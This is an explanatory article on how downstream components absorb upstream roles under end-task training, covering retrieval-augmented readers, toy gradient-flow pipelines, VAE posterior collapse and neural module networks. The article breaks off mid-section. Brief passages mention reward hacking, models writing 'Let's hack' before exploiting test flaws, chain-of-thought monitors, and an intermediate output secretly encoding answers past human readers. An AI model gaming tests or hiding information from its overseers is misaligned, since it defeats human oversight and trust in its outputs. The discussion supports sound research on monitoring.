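# How Downstream Components Absorb Upstream Roles in Trained Pipelines

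## Pipelines, roles and training on the final answer

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which the output of one component becomes an input to the next. A common kind answers factual questions in two steps. A retriever searches a large body of text, such as Wikipedia, and selects a few passages. A reader, usually a language model, then receives the question and those passages and writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave this design its current name, retrieval-augmented generation, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

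The retriever's role is to supply facts, and the reader's is to turn them into an answer. But the reader is a language model already trained on a great deal of text before it is connected to a retriever, so its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) already hold many of the facts people ask about. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, Lewis and colleagues' system was right 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes an "ambiguous and opaque division of labour" between the facts stored in such a system's parameters and those it retrieves.

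The retriever is the *upstream component*, the reader is the *downstream component*, and the passages the retriever sends to the reader are the *intermediate output*. A component's *role* is the job its designer assigned to it. The retriever's role, for example, is to find passages that contain the answer. A *direct route* carries the original input to the downstream component without going through the intermediate output. The reader has one because it receives the question as well as the passages. *End-task training* scores only the final answer. *Absorption* happens when the downstream component does the work assigned to the upstream component, so the upstream component doesn't need to do it.

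The direct route is visible in the formula that Lewis and colleagues trained. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for a passage and $y$ for the answer:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum runs over the few passages the retriever ranks highest. Each term multiplies the retriever's probability for a passage by the reader's probability for the answer given the question and that passage. If the reader gives the right answer the same probability whichever passage it sees, that probability factors out of the sum. The retriever's probabilities add up to one, so $p(y \mid x)$ is then just the reader's probability. Training raises $p(y \mid x)$ for right answers, and the objective has no separate term that scores the passages.

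Something similar happened in Lewis and colleagues' preliminary experiments. On some tasks, including story writing, the retriever began fetching the same documents regardless of the input. The reader learned to ignore them, and the system performed like the same reader without a retriever. They called this retrieval collapse. It is a mild case because a story needs few looked-up facts, so the reader had little work to absorb.

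### Correct, or relied on?

Two questions about an intermediate output are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is correct, meaning that it is what the component's role calls for. The second is how much the final answer changes when the intermediate output changes, which is called *reliance*. The table uses the example question from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), "What is the capital of Germany?"

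| | The answer relies on the passage | The answer does not rely on the passage |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage is correct** | The retriever fetches a passage naming Berlin. The reader takes "Berlin" from it. | The retriever fetches the same passage. The reader answers "Berlin" from memory and would have done so without it. |
| **The passage is wrong** | The retriever fetches an old passage naming Bonn, the capital of West Germany. The reader answers "Bonn". | The retriever fetches the passage about Bonn. The reader answers "Berlin" from memory. |

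Three of the four cells end in the right answer, so counting right answers exposes only the reader that said Bonn. Inspecting the passages exposes both cells in the bottom row. Neither check distinguishes the two cells in the top row, which have the same passage and the same answer.

Wallat and colleagues distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They call it post-rationalising when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. To test for this, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built for retrieval, pasted them into other documents and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. So its citations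 often follow surface matches. It is less clear where the answers came from, because a model can read a fact in one passage and then cite another.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether answers came from memory by replacing a value, typically a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asking the question again. A model that repeats the original value has used its memory. Across six open-weight models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. Within one model family, the rate rose from 1.2% at half a billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. The rate also depends on how implausible the edit is. For the 14-billion model, it was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off.

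Those are minorities. In the same study, one mid-sized model could produce the right value for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the false passage in 191 of those cases. Reliance therefore depends on how the passages are changed. If a reader can already produce the answer without passages, removing a true one may well leave its answer the same, but supplying one that contradicts that answer usually changes it.

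Abbas and colleagues also ran an automatic checker that tests whether a passage supports a claim. On all six models, it was no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They attribute this to the structure of the problem, since a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. Their set-up weakens that explanation, because the edits had removed the remembered value from every passage, and a good checker should have detected the mismatch. For ordinary, unedited passages, the structural point holds without an experiment, as the top row of the table shows.

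None of this yet says what training does, because Abbas and colleagues prompted ready-made models. Longpre and colleagues trained their readers on retrieved passages. They then swapped the answer in a passage for another name and kept only the questions the reader had got right before the swap. Their memorisation ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the reader gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio climbed from under 15% for the smallest reader to 50% or more for much larger ones. Readers that had trained on poorer passages also fell back on memory more. The same dependence can work in the retriever's favour. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a reader that took in many passages at once, and had trained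 with a good retriever, gave the memorised answer in less than 3.6% of cases on one question set and 8.5% on another.

The retriever seems to contribute less when answers are long. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) found that replacing the retrieved documents with random ones made no measurable difference to how factually correct the answers were.

Many cases also fall in the bottom-left cell, wrong but relied on. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which, in over 60% of cases, adding a passage, relevant or not, led models to drop a correct answer they could give without it. Better passages do not guarantee better answers either. *StaleBench* (2026) covers agents whose stored notes go out of date. Sorting the notes by date put the current version on top 46.2 percentage points more often, but one reader's accuracy then fell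 by 22.9 points, while another's rose by 6.6.

A reader that answers wrongly after a passage is edited is not necessarily reciting from memory, because memory can interfere with reading without replacing it. In *MemoReason* (2026), models did worse when the facts in a text were fictitious, but their wrong answers were rarely the remembered ones.

### What absorption is not

An upstream component may perform poorly. If the retriever fetches the passage about Bonn and the reader relies on it, the answer is wrong, and a better retriever would fix this. Under absorption, a better retriever changes little because the answers were not coming from the passages. Absorption can occur even when the retriever is excellent.

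An upstream component can also take over the work of a downstream one. Suppose the retriever is a language model and, instead of a passage, returns the sentence "The capital is Berlin", which the reader copies. The retriever has then done the whole task, and the answer depends completely on the intermediate output. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) shows a partial case in a neural module network, a model assembled from small components with named jobs. The module for finding dogs also did the work of the later module for picking out the black ones.

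Or the intermediate output may carry a hidden code. For example, the order of the passages could encode which answer the reader should give, and a person could read every word without noticing. The reader would then rely heavily on the passages, but not on what they state.

Absorption differs from all of these in that the downstream component relies little on the intermediate output and still does the job.

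### How training reaches each component

A neural network learns by *gradient descent*. Training computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer, then works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it. It makes those changes and repeats the process many times. In a pipeline, the calculation starts at the answer and runs backwards through the reader to the retriever, so the retriever's correction reflects what would have helped this particular reader in its current state.

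The calculation needs quantities that vary smoothly, but a passage is either picked or not. Lewis and colleagues get around this by weighting each passage by the retriever's probability, as in the formula above, so training can shift weight between passages. Only the few top-ranked passages are included. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) lists sparse gradients and retrieval collapse among the difficulties of training both components together.

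Some steps let no gradient through at all, such as a web search or a run of a computer program. *Reinforcement learning* does without one. The system makes attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the better-paid attempts more likely. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

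$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly training encourages or discourages answer $i$. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the comparison provides no training signal. When the reward depends on the outcome alone, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless search query in the middle of a right answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

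The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning between markers, but did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which partly explains the appeal of end-task training.

Developers use a *reward model* to score responses that a simple rule can't grade, such as essays. This network learns from pairs of responses in which people, or another model, preferred one to the other. Reward models are vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the system being trained finds responses that score well without being good. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only its end. A *generative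 reward model* writes a rationale and then a verdict on which response is better, and the verdict serves as the training signal. It is therefore a small pipeline itself, with the rationale upstream of the verdict.

*Chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, also fits this scheme, although a single network produces both parts. The reasoning is the intermediate output, and the model has a direct route from question to answer because the question remains in its context. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that reinforcement learning typically shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. They distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. The need arises because, in the architecture of today's language models, a long enough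 series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. On an easier question, the model may not need the written reasoning, like the reader that already knows about Berlin.

### Why people read intermediate outputs

To find the cause of a wrong answer, an engineer looks at the retrieved passages and, if they are wrong, blames the retriever. That inference holds only if the answer came from the passages. Subramanian and colleagues similarly note that when modules have drifted from their named jobs, it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. A strong reader model makes diagnosis harder still, because it answers more questions from memory and its accuracy then reveals less about the retrieval. *Hi-Q* (2026), which presents a method for refining search queries, deliberately uses a modest reader for this reason.

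People also read intermediate outputs to predict what a system will do. Models that exploit a flaw in their tests have often written beforehand that they would do so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues propose automatic monitors that read the reasoning and flag such cases. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that reasoning can help a monitor only if it adds information that isn't in the prompt.

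The last use is to step in by blocking an action, correcting a plan or replacing a document. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing documents worked in their system. They gave it a copy of Wikipedia from either December 2016 or December 2018 and asked who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between those dates. With the 2016 copy it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The answers followed the documents, even though this kind of system could sometimes answer without them. If the reader had absorbed the retriever's role, an operator could have installed the new Wikipedia, confirmed that the retriever was fetching the new pages, and still gotten the old names.

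## Why training on the final answer can leave earlier components idle

A pipeline with three adjustable numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, is enough to show absorption. The upstream component receives a number $x$ and outputs $z = ax$. The downstream component receives both $z$ and, directly, $x$, and outputs $bz + cx$. The correct final output is $x$, so the upstream component's role is to pass the input along and the downstream component's role is to output it.

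Substituting for $z$ gives an output of $(ab + c)x$. If $x$ has mean zero and variance one, half the average squared error is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab - c)^2$$

Every setting with $ab + c = 1$ gives a perfect final answer, where $ab$ is the upstream share of the answer and $c$ is the direct share. The whole answer travels through the upstream component when $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, and through the direct route when $a = 0$ and $c = 1$. With $a = b = 2$ and $c = -3$, the upstream path delivers four times the correct answer and the direct route subtracts the excess.

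Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when the data cannot distinguish between its possible values. The division of labour in this pipeline is non-identifiable because the loss depends only on the sum of the two shares, so more data would not help. Glasmachers (2017) makes the same point about large networks in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*: a designer has a role in mind for each module, but the training objective does not include that role, and it is hard to check even after training whether the module fulfils it.

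### Which solution training reaches

The loss ranks all these perfect settings equally, but gradient descent does not reach them equally easily. Write $r = 1 - ab - c$ for the remaining error. Differentiating $L$ gives the push that training applies to each number:

$$\text{on } a:\ rb \qquad \text{on } b:\ ra \qquad \text{on } c:\ r$$

Networks usually start with small random weights, so let $a = b = 0.1$ and $c = 0$. Then $r = 0.99$. The push on $c$ is 0.99 and the push on $a$ is 0.099, ten times smaller, because a change in $a$ affects the answer only after multiplication by $b$.

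To follow the whole run, take the idealised case of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow. Since $a$ and $b$ start equal and receive equal pushes, they stay equal. Whenever $c$ grows by a small amount, $a$ grows by $a$ times that amount, which means that $a = b = 0.1e^{c}$. Training stops when $ab + c = 1$, so the final $c$ solves

$$0.01\,e^{2c} + c = 1$$

The solution is $c \approx 0.935$, which leaves an upstream share of about 0.065.

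| Direct share $c$ | $a$ and $b$ | Upstream share $ab$ | Error $r$, also the push on $c$ | Push on $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.473 | 0.078 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.033 |
| 0.935 | 0.255 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient on $a$ is the product of $b$ and the remaining error $r$. At the start, $b$ is small, so the gradient is small too. By the time $b$ has grown, the direct route has removed most of the error. Once $r$ reaches zero, the upstream component receives no gradient, even if it contributes very little. Reinforcement learning can stall in the same way, because under GRPO a group of answers that are all correct produces no training signal.

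The upstream component could have learned its role, since training from the same start with $c$ fixed at zero leads to $ab = 1$. At the end of the run above, the component's output $z = 0.255x$ is an exact scaled copy of the input. An engineer who inspected $z$ would therefore find all the information there, even though only 6.5% of the answer comes through it.

The starting point matters a good deal:

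| Start | $a, b, c$ | Final direct share | Final upstream share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small weights | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| Larger weights | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Upstream component already trained | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Direct route already trained | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.012 |

The last row resembles a retrieval system whose reader already knows most of the answers before it is connected to a retriever. In the third row, training the upstream component in advance does not fully prevent absorption, because the downstream component still has to learn to use $z$. While it does, the direct route takes on two fifths of the work.

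### A small cost breaks the tie

So far the upstream component has kept a small share. We now add a penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda a^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda$ small. Weight decay, a common setting in neural network training, adds a penalty of this form for every weight.

At a resting point all three pushes are zero. The push on $c$ is still $r$, so $r = 0$. The push on $a$ is now $rb - \lambda a$, which is then zero only if $a = 0$. So $c$ must be 1, and the other perfect settings are no longer resting points.

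Training quickly brings $c$ to about 0.935. The parameters then drift slowly along the line of nearly perfect settings as $a$ shrinks and $c$ compensates. $b$ could also compensate by growing, but under gradient flow it rises only from about 0.255 to 0.263. The upstream share goes to zero. A smaller $\lambda$ slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends.

An equal penalty on all three weights still leaves the upstream route idle, because that route needs two weights and the direct route needs only one. The smallest penalty for an upstream share $p$ is $a^2 + b^2 = 2p$, reached when $a = b = \sqrt{p}$. The direct route supplies the rest with a penalty of $(1-p)^2$. The total is $1 + p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0$. Penalizing $c$ alone moves the work back upstream.

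### What the direct route can compute

In this example the direct route could do everything the upstream component could. Change the right answer to $x^2$, let $x$ follow the standard normal distribution, and let the upstream component output $z = ax^2$. The direct route stays linear and can still contribute only $cx$. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^2 - abx^2 - cx)^2\big] = 3(1-ab)^2 + c^2$$

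because $x^4$ averages 3 and $x^3$ averages zero. Any $c$ other than zero makes the error larger. Letting the direct route add a constant would let it match the average of $x^2$, but none of the variation around it. The upstream component has to learn, and from the small start it does, until $ab = 1$.

If we next give the direct route its own squaring unit, it can add $dx^2$, and the error becomes $3(1 - ab - d)^2$. This is the original problem with the error multiplied by three, which only speeds up training. Absorption therefore returns, and the run ends at $d \approx 0.935$ and $ab \approx 0.065$.

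The upstream component is at risk of being left idle when the direct route can do its particular job. Whether a component on that route can take over computing $x^2$, for example, depends on whether it has a way to square its input, not on its size. For the same reason, the choice of counting module matters in neural module networks. Often only part of a job can be absorbed. A reader may know the capital of Germany but not last week's election result, so it can take over only the first kind of lookup.

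### Chains with no way round

Cutting the direct route removes the competition, but it doesn't guarantee that upstream components learn. In a chain, the training signal that reaches an early weight is the remaining error multiplied by every later weight. If a chain has three weights of 0.1, the first receives a hundredth of the error.

Glasmachers stacked small identical modules, each of which had to pass ten possible inputs through four units and reproduce them. One module learned easily. Each further module multiplied the training time by roughly ten, and with five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. Training went even worse when the modules were stacked on a handwritten-digit classifier that reached about 99.3% accuracy alone. With two modules on top, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all the digits. With four, the network learned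 nothing, and its weights stayed near their starting values.

Another of these experiments trained a planner alongside a model of a small board-game world, which the planner used to test its moves. Joint training succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot in the game only turned on the spot, which avoided penalties. Training the world model first, on random moves, and then training the planner solved the problem.

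Glasmachers designed these toy problems to stress joint training, and methods have improved since 2017. The failures also differ from absorption in that they were obvious from the final score, because the system had no other way to get the answer, such as a direct route that could have hidden them.

### Posterior collapse

Researchers have studied idle upstream components most closely in the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. An encoder compresses an item of data $x$, such as an image or a sentence, into a short list of numbers $z$, the *latent code*. A decoder then rebuilds the item from the code. For each number in the code the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the system draws the number at random from the corresponding bell curve. Training maximises

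$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for this input, and $p(z)$ is the *prior*, a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first is from the second. For one number in the code it is

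$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\big)$$

This is zero only if $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, when the code is pure noise. So the objective penalizes any information the code carries about the input, but not what the decoder models without the code. In the toy pipeline, setting $\mu = ax$ would make the $\mu^2$ term average $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, which is the penalty on $a$ with $\lambda = 1$. Most pipelines have no such explicit penalty on the intermediate output, so they may be less prone to complete collapse than a VAE.

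*Posterior collapse* occurs when the posterior, the encoder's distribution of the code given the input, is the same as the prior for every input. The problem became well known in 2015, when Bowman and colleagues gave a VAE a text decoder that predicted each word from the words before it. During training, such a decoder reads the true earlier words, so most of the input reaches it without passing through the code. In most cases, the decoder did not use the code.

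### When ignoring the code is the best solution

Many researchers attributed the unused code to difficulties in optimisation. Early in training the code carries little information, so the quickest way to improve the objective is to eliminate the penalty for using it. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that the code should go unused even if optimisation were perfect.

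Their argument treats the negative of the objective as the length of a message that transmits $x$. On average, that length is at least

$$H(\text{data}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the data, the shortest average length any method can achieve. The second term is the price of inexact inference: $p(z \mid x)$ is the true posterior, which the decoder and the prior together imply, and $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's approximation to it.

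Suppose the decoder can model the data perfectly without the code. If it ignores the code, $x$ carries no information about $z$, so the true posterior equals the prior. The encoder can output the prior exactly, which makes the second term zero and the message as short as possible. If the decoder uses the code, the true posterior depends on $x$, usually in a way that a simple bell curve cannot match. The second term is then positive and the message is longer.

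The argument needs both of its assumptions. A decoder that can't model the data alone may gain more from using the code than it loses. If the encoder could match the true posterior exactly, the two solutions would score equally well, like the perfect settings of the toy pipeline before the penalty on $a$ was added.

Chen and colleagues drew from this the design rule that the decoder will model whatever it can locally, and only the remainder will go into the code. They therefore proposed restricting an image decoder to a small window of neighbouring pixels. The window is enough to model texture but not the overall shape of an object, so the code has to carry the shape. The linear direct route in the $x^2$ example worked the same way.

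### Collapse as non-identifiability

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that the true posterior equals the prior if and only if the code is non-identifiable. The code is non-identifiable, for given data and parameters, if $p(x \mid z)$ is the same for every value of $z$.

The proof takes one application of Bayes' rule:

$$p(z \mid x) = p(z)\,\frac{p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}$$

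By Bayes' rule, the posterior $p(z \mid x)$ is the prior $p(z)$ multiplied by $p(x \mid z)/p(x)$. If $p(x \mid z)$ does not vary with $z$, it equals its average, $p(x)$, so the fraction is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the fraction must be 1 for every $z$, so $p(x \mid z)$ cannot vary. In a retrieval system, this happens when the reader gives the answer the same probability whichever passage it sees.

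Suppose a model is fit to 5,000 data points from two well-separated clusters, and its code is meant to indicate each point's cluster. In one best-fitting solution, the model's two clusters match the real ones. In another, both of the model's clusters have the same distribution, which a flexible decoder turns into the full two-cluster pattern. The two solutions fit the data equally well, but in the second the code doesn't indicate which real cluster a point came from. The model has the right number of clusters and inference is exact, so neither a misspecified model nor a poor approximation explains the collapse.

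The theorem describes collapsed solutions but doesn't predict which of several equally good solutions training will reach. Results from the toy pipeline suggest that this depends on starting points and learning speeds. The theorem also covers only exact collapse, whereas real systems usually end up close to it.

Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network*, extended the idea to near-collapse. The remedy of Wang and colleagues was a decoder that maps different codes to different distributions, but those distributions can still be almost identical. Kinoshita and colleagues require a minimum difference, so that the decoder function $f$ satisfies

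$$\|f(z) - f(z')\| \ge L\,\|z - z'\|$$

for every pair of codes. From this they derive a lower bound on the distance between posterior and prior that does not fall as $L$ rises. A large $L$ restricts what the decoder can express. The guarantee is also about reliance only: the output must respond to the code, but the code need not contain what a designer hoped for.

### Collapse without a powerful decoder

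Linear VAEs also collapse, even though their decoder only multiplies the code by a matrix and is about as weak as a decoder can be. Strong decoders therefore can't be the whole cause. Wang and Ziyin (2022) found the exact condition for collapse in these linear models in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*.

The one-dimensional case needs only a few lines. Let the data have variance $v$. The encoder's mean is $ax$, its spread is 1, and the decoder outputs $bz$ with an assumed noise variance $s$. Let $\beta$ be a weight on the KL term, normally 1. Apart from constants, the loss is

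$$\frac{1}{2s}\big[v(1-ab)^2 + b^2\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}va^2$$

The $b^2$ appears because the decoder amplifies the random noise in the code. Start from a collapsed model, with $a = b = 0$, and make $a$ slightly different from zero. To leading order, the best response is $b = va$, and the loss then changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}va^2\Big(\beta - \frac{v}{s}\Big)$$

Sending a little information lowers the loss only if $v > \beta s$. With more dimensions, the same test applies to each principal direction of the data, and the code collapses completely when $\beta s$ is at least as large as the largest variance. Wang and Ziyin attribute the collapse to the penalty on the code's mean, which conflicts with accurate reconstruction. They also tested non-linear networks on synthetic data and images of handwritten digits, and the linear theory predicted the point of collapse well.

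*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for deep, non-linear VAEs. On small greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the largest variance in any direction was 23.78, and the KL term fell to zero as the decoder's noise variance passed that value. A convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing collapsed near its predicted threshold of 22.15. The paper describes the criterion as independent of architecture, which is too broad, because the analysis assumes independent Gaussian noise on every pixel and so excludes decoders that predict each pixel from earlier ones. The analysis also tests only small departures from the collapsed solution, so it could miss a much better solution further away.

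These linear results show that an encoder can fall idle even without a strong decoder, and they are often cited against the view that strong decoders cause collapse. But a linear decoder with a collapsed code does not take over the encoder's work. As Wang and Ziyin observe, it outputs the same average image every time, so the failure is visible in the output. Absorption requires a decoder that can do the job another way, so decoder capacity still matters for absorption.

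### An encoder that lags behind

In the linear model, the collapsed solution is either the best one available or an unstable point that training can leave. But deep networks can get stuck at the collapsed solution even when better ones exist. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* by observing a collapse during training.

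The experiment used 20,000 artificial sequences of ten symbols each to train a VAE whose code was a single number. The encoder and decoder were both LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one item at a time. The measurements, taken at four stages of training on 500 held-out sequences, were the encoder's mean code and the mean of the true posterior under the current decoder. The posterior mean could be computed numerically because the code was a single number.

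The encoder's mean and the true posterior mean both began near zero for every sequence. Then the true posterior means spread out, so the decoder was beginning to use different codes for different sequences, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. Later the true posterior means returned to zero, and training ended in collapse.

The objective has an equivalent form that explains the retreat:

$$\log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

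The second term penalises any mismatch between the encoder and the true posterior. Training can reduce this penalty by improving the encoder or by making the decoder stop depending on the code. When the encoder lags far behind the true posterior, the decoder can end up ignoring the code.

To fix this, He and colleagues train the encoder almost to convergence before each decoder update, typically with 30 to 100 encoder updates. They return to ordinary training once the code stops gaining information, usually within five passes through the data. In the toy pipeline, making $a$ learn ten times faster similarly raises the final upstream share from 0.065 to about 0.45. Training $a$ alone to convergence first gives $a = 10$, and the upstream component then performs the whole task.

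### The remedies and what they cost

He et al. compared their method with others on Yahoo texts, using a code of 32 numbers. In the table, a lower score means a better fit to unseen text, and the KL column gives the value of the KL term. A number in the code is active if its mean varies noticeably between texts.

| Method | Score | KL | Active numbers in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no code | 328.0 | – | – |
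| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| KL annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| Weaker, convolutional decoder (earlier work) | at most 332.1 | 10.0 | – |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra encoder updates and annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 15.0 |

KL annealing starts with a small weight on the KL term and raises it to 1, here over the first ten passes through the data. This gives the encoder time to become useful while the penalty for using the code is small, but on these texts the code still ended up empty. Keeping the weight low throughout training does fill the code, but the fit gets worse if the weight is very low. Weakening the decoder involves a similar tradeoff.

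Extra encoder updates combined with annealing beat the language model that had no code. So ordinary training had missed a better solution for this decoder than ignoring the code. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' argument, which applies to decoders that can model the data fully. The improvement took more than twice the training time on Yahoo and almost four times on a set of Yelp reviews.

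The differences in score are small. The ordinary VAE, whose code was empty, and the VAE with extra encoder updates differ by 0.8 in 329, or about 0.25%. Someone who saw only the scores would have little reason to suspect that the ordinary VAE's encoder did nothing.

In machine translation, the direct route is more literal because the decoder can read the source sentence itself. McCarthy, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Variational Neural Machine Translation by Promoting Mutual Information*, added a latent code to such a system. Even with annealing, the KL term fell to 0.001. They then rewarded information in the code directly and added a second, simpler decoder that had to predict which words the translation would contain, in any order, from the code alone. The code therefore had to carry information about the translation.

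This worked without weakening the main decoder, and the KL term rose to 0.17. The average error per word-piece barely changed, from 3.17 to 3.16. On Romanian to English, the new system scored 34.76 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, against 34.73 for an ordinary system with no code. On German to English the gain was larger, 31.39 against 30.89. Using an intermediate output may do little to improve the final answer, which helps explain why training on that answer doesn't lead a downstream component to use it.

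Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, returns to the vanishing gradient by examining the spread $\sigma$ of each number in the code. The KL term pushes $\sigma$ towards 1 with strength $1/\sigma - \sigma$, and reconstruction pushes it down. Both pushes fade as $\sigma$ nears 1, so the outcome depends on which fades faster. Suppose the push from reconstruction shrinks as $(1-\sigma)^2$. It is then about 5% of the opposing push at $\sigma = 0.9$ and about 0.5% at $\sigma = 0.99$. Past a certain point the encoder cannot recover. Demisse argues that the push from reconstruction fades especially fast with decoders that predict each pixel from earlier ones.

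The proposed remedy adds less noise to the code than the KL term accounts for. The system draws the code with spread $\sigma^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at least 1, but computes that term from $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 3$, for example, the actual spread is about 0.51. On handwritten digits, this reduced the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 of 30 to one. The strongest setting worsened images generated from random codes, because the codes in use had moved away from the prior.

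Demisse also trained two VAEs on CIFAR-10 with a PixelCNN decoder, which generates an image pixel by pixel and reads the true earlier pixels during training. The ordinary VAE scored 3.518 bits per dimension and the modified one 3.494, where lower is better. This small gap is hard to interpret because the modified objective undercounts the information in the code. In the ordinary model, 378 of the 512 numbers in the code had collapsed, while none had in the modified model. When each decoder had to rebuild images from the code and its own earlier pixels instead of the true ones, only the modified model's images kept details of the particular input.

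## Neural module networks and the choice of counting module

Each module in a neural module network has a name, such as *find* or *filter*, so a person can write down what it should output and compare that with its actual output. It is harder to tell whether a VAE's encoder is doing its job, because nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers in its code.

The network answers a question by running a small program. A parser turns the sentence into a program, and the modules, most of them small neural networks, carry it out. For the sentence "All the dogs are black" the program is

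`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

Subramanian and colleagues built such a network for NLVR2, a dataset that pairs two photographs with a sentence and asks whether the sentence is true of them. An object detector first proposes 36 rectangular boxes per image. The find module gives each box a probability of containing a dog. The filter module takes those probabilities and lowers them for anything that isn't black. The count module turns a list of probabilities into a number, and equal compares two numbers. In a simplified image with five boxes, the correct outputs are:

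| Box | find[dogs] | filter[black](find[dogs]) |
|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 1 | 1 |
| Another black dog | 1 | 1 |
| White dog | 1 | 0 |
| Black cat | 0 | 0 |
| Red ball | 0 | 0 |
| **Count** | **3** | **2** |

The counts differ, so the answer is False. End-task training provides only this answer as a label. Any two different counts would also give False, and a count of three could equally come from the cat, the ball and one dog. The label therefore gives the `find` module very little guidance about which boxes to choose.

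Subramanian and colleagues gave this network correct programs instead of relying on a parser, so a wrong program could not be the cause of wrong intermediate outputs.

### Three ways to count

Every program for NLVR2 has a count module near its end, and the training signal reaches find and filter through it. Subramanian and colleagues worried that an expressive count module might learn to perform their roles itself, so they compared three designs. Here $p_i$ denotes the probability that count receives for box $i$, and $v_i$ denotes the box's visual features, a list of numbers describing its contents.

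*Layer-count* weights the features by the probabilities, adds them up and passes the result through two small networks, $F_2$ and then $F_1$:

$$\text{count} = F_1\Big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(F_2\big(\textstyle\sum_i p_i v_i\big)\big)\Big)$$

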